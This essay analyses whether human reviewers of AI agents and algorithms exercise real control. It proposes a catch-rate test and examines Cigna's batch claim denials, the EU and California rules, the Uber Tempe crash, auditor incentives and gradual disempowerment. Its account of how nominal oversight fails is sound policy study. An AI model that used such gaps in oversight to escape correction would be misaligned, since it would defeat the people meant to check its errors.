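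Too little time to act can be enough to prevent real control. Wagner cites research in which drivers of partly automated cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If the car gives five seconds' warning of a crash, the driver is present, licensed and liable, but can't do much about it. Border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

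### A test for control

These accounts list different conditions, but most of what they have in common is the requirement that the person would probably have changed the output if it had been wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a similar question from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room while Federer is winning. Rain then stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees him win and turns off the television. Federer later wins the real match, so the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if he had lost. On Nozick's account, this isn't knowledge. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a correct payment without looking has made the right decision, but would also have approved an incorrect one.

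Nozick also requires that the person would believe the claim if it were true, and control needs a matching condition. A reviewer who blocks every payment stops all the wrong ones without exercising any judgment. So the reviewer must also leave correct outputs alone. With H as the share of wrong outputs that a person stops and F as the share of right ones, a simple measure of control is

H − F.

A reviewer who stops 70% of wrong payments and 2% of right ones scores 68 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin overrides the agent often but scores zero, because they stop half of each. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while real users of the same product refuse about 3% of all requests. If the two groups behave alike, the score is about 11 points.

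The conditions listed by Sterz and colleagues and by Wagner still help explain why someone fails the test. To stop an error, a person has to examine the output, recognise the error and succeed in acting on it. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 80% and 90%, the person stops about 65% of errors. If managers overrule nine in ten of the reviewer's objections, the chance of acting successfully falls to 10% and the person stops about 7%. Training that raised recognition from 80% to 95% would lift the total only to about 9%, so the firm would do much better to give the reviewer more authority.

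A reviewer can also have real control over some kinds of error but not others. For example, a reviewer may reliably catch a payment with an extra zero but never catch a forged invoice, and so control the size of payments but not who receives them.

### An insurance doctor with 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures it accepts for them. According to former employees, software flags the mismatches and company doctors sign off on the denials in batches without seeing any patient records (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*). One former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Internal spreadsheets cited in ProPublica's investigation showed that Cigna's doctors refused to pay 300,000 claims this way in two months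 of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to HealthLeaders.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 100 doctors for six hours every working day over the two months. Whether doctors review claims or only sign them can therefore greatly affect employment.

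Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement to InsuranceNewsNet, it added that patients aren't denied care, because the review happens only after treatment. A class action reported by the Associated Press (2023) alleges that Cigna failed to examine claims individually, which California law requires. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it rested on a misunderstanding of how the process works.

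The test of real control is the same whether the review comes before or after treatment, since a wrong denial can still leave a patient with a bill. It depends on what the doctors could see. If a patient had an unusual condition that justified a medical test, the evidence would be in the patient's record, and a doctor who didn't open the record couldn't have found it. So if the former employees are right, the sign-off was nominal for errors of that kind, even if most of the denials were correct.

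### A reviewer who never disagrees

A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or the system may nearly always be right. Rare disagreement counts as a sign that the reviewer lacks real influence under Wagner's criteria, but not under the counterfactual test, which is about what the reviewer would do if an output were wrong.

Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong and a reviewer who checks 72 a day catches 70% of the errors. Leaving false alarms aside, this good reviewer will override the agent about once every 20 working days, and more than three weeks in four will pass without an override. A record with no overrides would become suspicious only after about 4,300 reviews, or 60 working days, when the chance of a good reviewer having such a record falls below 5%. Even then, the firm could draw that conclusion only if it already knew the agent's error rate. Planting errors would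 show sooner whether the reviewer is catching them.

Judging reviewers by how often they disagree could also do harm. If the firm expected them to override 1% of payments, most of the payments they overrode would have to be correct. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that British and European data protection guidance has nonetheless treated very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

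### A reviewer who may not intervene

A reviewer who sees that a payment is wrong but cannot stop it fails the test for lack of causal power. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that powerlessness also affects how people see their position. Participants oversaw a system in which a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one.

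A person can have formal authority to overrule an algorithm without having real control over the decision. Wagner discusses police officers at borders who receive an algorithm's suggestions about which passengers to search. The officers are allowed to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use each search to find out how well the algorithm works. If the officers search whoever the algorithm selects, the algorithm is in effect deciding who gets searched.

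The powerless reviewer may still contribute to control by reporting the bad payment to a manager who can cancel it. Together they pass the test if the manager reads the report in time to stop the bank from transferring the money, but not if the manager reads such reports at a weekly meeting, after the transfer has gone through.

### An auditor who sees 1%

If an auditor checks a random 1% of an agent's payments and catches 70% of the errors in that sample, the chance of catching any particular wrong payment is 0.7%. Even if the auditor can shut the agent down, they have little control over single payments, and the money has already gone by the time they check.

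The answer is different if the question is whether the agent should be running. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments a day and normally gets 0.1% wrong, but a faulty update raises this to 2%. The 100 payments the auditor checks each day now contain two errors on average, and the auditor finds an average of 1.4. If they stop the agent whenever they find at least two errors in one day, they have about a 79% chance of stopping it within three days. Under normal conditions, the same rule would stop it needlessly about once in 430 days. The auditor probably controls the agent's general behaviour, although the agent could send 600 wrong payments in those three days.

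Whether a company needs control over every action or only over the system as a whole depends on whether it can undo the damage. It can usually recover a misdirected payment or absorb the loss, but nobody can undo an air strike. A company can control the system with one auditor, but to control every action it must have a person, or an adequate machine, check each one first.

### Other reasons to have a person there

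Catching errors is one of nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues identify for a human role. They complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain which purpose they have in mind. The last column of the table gives an example of how to tell whether each role is working.

| Role | What the person is there to do | A sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, allow for unusual circumstances and counter bias | The person changes wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone |
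| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | The person stops it in time during drills |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | The reasons match the actual grounds for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Those people feel that someone has treated them with respect |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Outsiders can find out who is answerable |
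| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted, or represent human values | The public accepts the arrangement once it knows how it works |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | People have time to object before a decision takes effect |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Someone has the job |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | Users can get what they need from it |

One person can fill several of these roles and can fail at one while succeeding at another. A benefits officer who never changes the software's decision may still explain it clearly and treat the claimant with respect. A required two-day wait for a signature on a large payment gives a supplier time to report that the bank details are wrong, even if the signer reads nothing.

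Some of the other roles still depend on control. An officer who doesn't know why the software refused a claim can only invent a justification. A claimant who learns that a sympathetic listener had no power to help may feel worse treated than if no one had listened. But adding friction doesn't require control, and hardly requires a person, because a timer can delay a payment just as well.

Only the warm-body role exists to provide employment. A legislature could openly require a person for that reason, even if the job improved no decisions. But presenting the job to the public as a safeguard would be misleading.

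### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Governments have often written human oversight into their rules without checking whether people can do it. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for human input that is "meaningful".

Green argues that none of the three approaches provides reliable protection. An organisation can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves them all. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and the evidence Green reviews suggests they often don't. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.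 Police in London, by contrast, trusted a facial recognition system too much, believing its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

Documents that call for meaningful input generally require reviewers to have authority, understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much. Green replies that many officials already have the authority and use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that over-reliance persists even after training.

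*State v. Loomis* shows how confused the purpose of oversight can become. In this 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green points out, a score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences. The court had shown that the judge's decision didn't depend on the score in this case, but not that the judge would have noticed if the score was wrong.

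Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes bad algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. Even perfect reviewers couldn't fix a tool that is unjust when it works as intended, as critics say police facial recognition is.

Green would replace the assumption that people can oversee algorithms with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides whether city departments may use surveillance technology. Green would leave most of the work to the algorithm if it is trustworthy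 and the decision needs little discretion. He would have only people decide if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, with an algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think it is too early to give up on human oversight. They point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and to designs that divide the work better. In one design, the machine produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine uses that answer. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's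 mistakes.

These examples show that oversight can work, but not that it will work wherever a law requires it, so there is still a case for testing it first. Under institutional oversight, a council that receives forty technical reports a year could approve them out of habit too. Institutional oversight would also require different staff. An agency might need a few specialists to run experiments before adopting a tool, and then fewer reviewers, or none, if the experiments showed that reviewers didn't help.

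### What the law requires

Laws in force or on the way by late 2026 require more than a human's presence, to different degrees. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it and stop it, according to Sterz and colleagues. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing very specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and for omitting any requirement to understand the system's input.

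These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed this year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene. The word "solely" leaves room for organizations to avoid the rule by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. In guidance quoted by Wagner, European regulators tried to close this gap by stating that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that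 the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person to the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having someone at the bank approve or refuse the loan therefore doesn't take the case outside Article 22 if the score determines the outcome in practice.

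The court thus looked at how much the score influenced the decision rather than whether a person was present, which is close to the counterfactual test. A regulator could measure that influence by checking how many applicants with low scores still get loans. But if the scores are accurate, a careful loan officer will also refuse most of those applicants. High agreement between scores and decisions is therefore not enough to show that nobody is exercising judgment. That would take further evidence, such as how officers respond to scores that are known to be wrong.

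Rules from California's privacy regulator on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties, which include giving notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore either accept the duties or pay for a real reviewer, though a business that expects little enforcement may prefer to pay someone just to sign off on the output.

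A separate California law, in force since January 2025, is relevant to cases like Cigna's. It allows only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires that person to consider the patient's own circumstances.

| Rule | Competence | Time | Authority | Required rate of catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required, with training | Not stated | Required | None, though oversight must be effective |
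| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance only | Not stated | In guidance only | None |
| California privacy rules | Must be able to interpret the output | Not stated, but analysis takes some | Required for the exemption | None |
| California health insurance law | Licence and clinical competence | Not stated, but the patient's circumstances need attention | The professional makes the decision | None |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, although time is the easiest of the three requirements to check. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes to read a 2,000-word case file, so an approval logged after 20 seconds is good evidence that nobody read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that someone did, because a reviewer can leave the file open without reading it. Regulators could check competence with an exam, and authority by following a sample of objections to see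 whether they changed anything.

The most direct measure would be how many known errors the reviewers stop and how many correct decisions they leave alone. Margondai and colleagues recommend that regulators write oversight duties as performance standards of this kind rather than as staffing requirements, with detection and intervention rates for people and machines together.

Such a standard might reduce the number of overseers. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment would have met an 85% standard with nobody approving commands. A rule that only required a human approver would have created work for people whose refusals added almost nothing. A law meant to secure both jobs and control would have to measure the share of errors that people stop after the automated checks.

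## Why employers might pay for a signature

A law can require a firm to have a person approve an agent's output, but the firm usually decides how much of that person's time to pay for. That decision depends on what a mistake would cost the firm, which may be much less than the harm the mistake does.

### How much review a firm will buy

Suppose a reviewer costs w a minute and a fraction p of an agent's outputs are wrong. Each error that gets through costs the firm L. After t minutes of review, a fraction e^(−kt) of the errors remain undetected, where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds them. The firm's expected cost per output is

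w·t + p·L·e^(−kt).

Reviewing for slightly longer costs w a minute and saves k·p·L·e^(−kt) a minute. The firm should continue until the two are equal, which happens at

t* = ln(kpL/w)/k.

If kpL is no greater than w, even the first few seconds of review cost more than they save, so the firm should buy none.

Suppose a minute of review costs $1 (w), an output has a 0.001 chance of containing an error (p), and k, which sets how quickly review catches errors, is 0.5. If an error does $10,000 of harm and the firm bears all of it, the firm buys about 3.2 minutes of review per output, which catches 80% of errors. The review costs $3.22 and the remaining errors cost an average of $2, compared with $10 without review. If the firm bears only $1,500 of the harm, it expects to lose just $1.50 per unreviewed output, so it buys no review. Other people then bear an average of $8.50 per output, most of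 which $3.22 of review would have prevented.

If the law still requires a human, this firm pays only for a signature. If a reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on each output, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did on each claim, each signature costs two cents and the reviewer catches about 1% of errors. To cover ten million outputs a day, with each person working six hours, the firm would employ about 89,000 people for the longer review and about 560 for signatures alone.

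The table shows how the firm's choice changes with the other quantities.

| Case | Loss the firm bears per error | Error rate | k | Minutes of review | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears all the harm | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Firm bears half the harm | $5,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 60% |
| All the harm, faster reviewer | $10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 15% of the harm, faster reviewer | $1,500 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |
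| All the harm, better agent | $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Tools that help reviewers work faster can reduce the reviewing time a careful firm pays for, but they can also lead a less careful firm to start reviewing. If a better agent makes a fifth as many errors, even a firm that pays for all the harm from those errors stops reviewing.

The formula overstates the value of review because it assumes that every error is detectable and that reviewers start finding errors immediately. If half the errors could not be detected from the file, the fully liable firm would buy 1.8 minutes of review and catch only 30% of all errors. If a reviewer had to read for five minutes before noticing anything, a full review would bring the firm's cost to $10.22 per output, and skipping review would be cheaper.

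### Making mistakes cost the firm more

A firm may bear only part of the harm because victims don't notice the error, can't prove what caused it or can't afford to sue. The $1,500 in the example is the firm's average loss if 15% of victims win full compensation. Requiring firms to keep records of what their agents did could help more victims prove their case. If half of victims succeeded, L would rise to $5,000 and the firm would buy 1.8 minutes of review. If only 15% succeeded, courts could still make the firm's expected loss equal the full harm by awarding about $67,000 for each successful claim.

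Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they let the firm choose its verification budget. The budget rises with the part of the risk that the firm has to pay for, and falls to the minimum as that part approaches zero. They therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm, but not where the harm is spread thinly or the law is weakly enforced. They recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that auditors can examine.

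Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. A court might accept a human approval as evidence of care. If a signature thereby lowered the firm's expected loss per error from $10,000 to $1,500, the firm's total cost per output would fall from $5.22 with a proper review to $1.52 with a signature. The firm would then want the signature even if no law required one. Courts could remove this motive by asking how many errors the reviewer catches instead of whether someone approved the output.

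Insurance can strengthen or weaken the reason to review. If an insurer charges $10 per output whatever the firm does, the firm gains nothing by checking. If the insurer charges $2 to firms whose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, the firm saves $8 by spending $3.22 on review. Insurance also helps when an error could do more damage than the firm could pay for, since a company with $1 million has little reason to worry about whether a claim is for $5 million or $50 million.

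A regulator could also act before anyone is hurt. Suppose it planted one error in every 10,000 outputs and fined the firm $20,000 for each one a reviewer approved. Skipping review would then cost the firm another $2 per output on average. The firm that bears only $1,500 per real error would pay for 1.1 minutes of review per output and catch 43% of errors, provided its reviewers couldn't recognise the planted ones.

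All these measures give the firm a reason to reduce errors by whatever means is cheapest, which may not involve people. If an automated check stopped 90% of the errors, a firm that bore the full $10,000 would not pay for human review to catch the rest unless people were unusually good at spotting what the machine missed. Liability can therefore make an AI system safer without creating any oversight jobs.

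### The backup driver in Tempe

Someone may have to take the blame for a failure, as well as pay compensation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

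Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. American journalists focused on the pilots' serious mistake and said much less about the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft.

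Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The only sign operators had was patients' complaints of pain. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the press reported it. Elish suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could at least see that something was wrong.

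Elish also discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency unless braking could prevent the crash altogether, and relied on the driver to respond otherwise. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radar signals might interfere.

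Vasquez looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that a video had streamed on Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, and that Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Defence lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program while the video played on another phone.

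Vasquez thus had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone implies, at least in the final seconds. But Uber controlled the conditions that made inattention likely and dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more test cars. Its supervisors rarely watched footage from the driver-facing cameras, although in under a year they had caught 18 drivers using phones against the rules. Afterward, Uber brought back the second employee and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

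The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The defence argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

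Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, and the state's governor stopped the company's tests. But only Vasquez was convicted. In the review model, L includes the settlement and the lost testing time, which might persuade a company to put a second person back in the car. The conviction is not included because it costs the company almost nothing.

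### Taking the blame for a living

If someone has to take the blame, a firm could pay a person to do it. Catalini and colleagues expect something like this to become a leading form of human work. A doctor or engineer would check some of the machine's output and vouch for all of it. In their view, a client who hires such an expert is paying for someone to accept responsibility if the work turns out badly, not for "inspection minutes."

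One reviewer would struggle to pay for the harm caused by the errors they miss. On the earlier figures, a reviewer who spends 3.2 minutes on each output can approve about 25,700 a year and will miss about five errors, which do $51,000 of harm. A well-paid reviewer could perhaps insure against that. One who signs off an output every 1.2 seconds approves about four million a year and lets through $41 million of harm, which no salary could cover. The victims would have to recover the money from the firm or go uncompensated. In most legal systems, employers have to pay for harm their staff negligently cause at work, so an employee's signature may not protect the firm's money.

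Large companies and insurers are better able to bear financial losses. Catalini and colleagues expect leading experts to cluster in a few firms rich enough to guarantee the results of agents' work. Such a firm would sell the guarantee along with the work and need experts to decide which risks to accept. But its capital would cover the losses, and one expert's decision could apply to millions of similar outputs, so the business could be large without employing many people.

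People can lose things that a company can't, such as their liberty or a professional licence, and could ask for extra pay for risking them. Someone who would accept a criminal conviction only for $2 million should want about $20,000 a year to take a 1% annual risk of one. But workers who don't know the risk will accept too little, and those who badly need the job may take it at the ordinary wage.

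The arrangement is easiest to defend if the person can refuse to sign. An engineer who may lose a licence over an unsafe bridge has a reason to inspect the design carefully and the authority to reject it. The same threat can't make a person examine a claim properly in 1.2 seconds. Paying for that signature gives the employer a person who can be punished for mistakes, without making the public any safer.

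### Auditors who need their clients

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may approve bad work to keep a client or a job. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report.

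The auditors also had a strong reason to lie. If an auditor with 15 clients would lose one by reporting honestly and all 15 if the regulator discovered a false report, lying would be more profitable unless the chance of discovery was above one in 15. The regulator seldom checked, and plants could look for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the measurements they reported, and the plants were in effect paying for their signatures.

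*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, covering 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a reformed system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

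Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Under the reformed one, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which would bring the rate to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one. So the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

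The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment and central payment from those of the repeat measurements or the higher pay. They do have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The changes probably reinforce one another. For example, an auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

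In a similar system for AI, a regulator would choose the auditor, a levy on AI companies would cover the fee, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. This would cost more than letting companies choose their own auditors, partly because it would employ more people. But the two teams' findings would be harder to compare than repeat measurements of a chimney's emissions, because auditors might reasonably disagree about whether an agent's behaviour was deceptive.

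### Overseers on the payroll

Many overseers work for the company whose systems they oversee, so their employer can fire them. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

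OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It didn't give details, but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

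The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them like anyone else. But when the employer writes the confidentiality rules, investigates the breach and decides the penalty, colleagues may find it hard to tell a justified dismissal from a punishment for dissent. They may become more cautious even if the company acted fairly.

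Paying outside assessors centrally, as in the Gujarat model, would protect their income but would not guarantee them access to the company's systems, which they need to find anything. Employees have that access, but they depend on the company for their wages. One possible compromise is to let an independent panel decide whether a company may dismiss someone in an oversight role. The panel would also need to see the company's sensitive material and would have to allow dismissals for real misconduct.

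### Well-paid certifiers and low-paid moderators

Oversight could be a well-paid or poorly paid profession, depending partly on which tasks the machine takes. The remaining work requires more expertise if the machine takes the simple tasks, and less if it takes the hard ones. Autor and Thompson illustrate this in *Beyond Job Displacement* with two clerical jobs that computers partly automated over about four decades.

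| Occupation | What computers took over | Change in wages | Change in employment | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% | About −5% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | −13% | +175% | About +139% |

The last column multiplies the other two changes to give the change in total pay. Accounting clerks kept the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks kept mainly counting and stocking, which more people could do. Total pay more than doubled for inventory clerks, whose work became less skilled, and fell slightly for accounting clerks, whose work became more skilled. Making oversight more expert could therefore raise overseers' wages without spreading more income among workers.

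Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. Employment also depends on how much work there is to do, so a large enough increase in AI output could still create more jobs for expert overseers.

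A senior accountant who certifies an agent's accounts resembles the accounting clerks. The agent does the calculations and leaves the accountant the unusual transactions, which few people can judge. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules, are closer to the inventory clerks. Software finds suspicious posts, and written rules settle many decisions, so a company can train new moderators quickly. Many work for contractors and have to meet speed targets, and some spend their days looking at violent material. The work can be exhausting and require careful judgment, but it won't necessarily pay well when many other people could do it.

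Whether a checking task counts as expert work depends on the job. Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is a simple task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. Matching invoices may be the hardest part of a trainee's work and the easiest part of a finance manager's. If an agent takes over the matching, the trainee's remaining work becomes less skilled and the manager's becomes more skilled.

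An employer who wants only a signature has removed the hardest part of the job, deciding whether the output is right. Pay should be low if anyone may sign, but if only a doctor may sign, the employer must pay a doctor's wage for work that uses little of that doctor's knowledge. A licensing rule can therefore keep an overseer's pay high even when the overseer controls nothing. Where machines can legally do the job, the cost of the compute that could replace an overseer still limits the wage.

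### What being needed is worth

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. If AI systems take over these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Human oversight might seem to solve this problem, because people would still be needed to do it.

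An overseer's bargaining power depends on what stops when they refuse to work, so people who approve outputs have more of it than people who only monitor them. Someone who approves an output every 1.2 seconds gets through 18,000 in a six-hour day. If each output earns the firm $1, losing that person costs $18,000 a day. The firm can find a replacement by the next morning if anyone may sign, but if only licensed specialists may sign and hiring one takes six months, the loss could exceed $2 million, so the specialist can demand high pay.

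Overseers could use that bargaining power to demand higher pay or enough time to check properly. Higher pay would leave their control unchanged. If signers collectively refused to approve anything in less than 3.2 minutes, the firm with ten million outputs a day would need about 89,000 signers instead of 560. It might agree if the delay cost less than stopping production, but it would also have a strong reason to automate the checks, move the work abroad or lobby to change the law. Overseers would need protection from dismissal to hold out, and individual employees who refuse to sign usually have much less protection than a united profession.

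But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people in general, not only those with jobs. A government that depends on the work and taxes of 100 million people has a reason to keep most of them content. If it came to depend on 5 million overseers instead, the other 95 million would lose their influence over it unless the overseers used theirs on everyone's behalf. The overseers might not, since their employers would be paying them, like much of today's guard labour, to make sure others' work serves the employers' aims.
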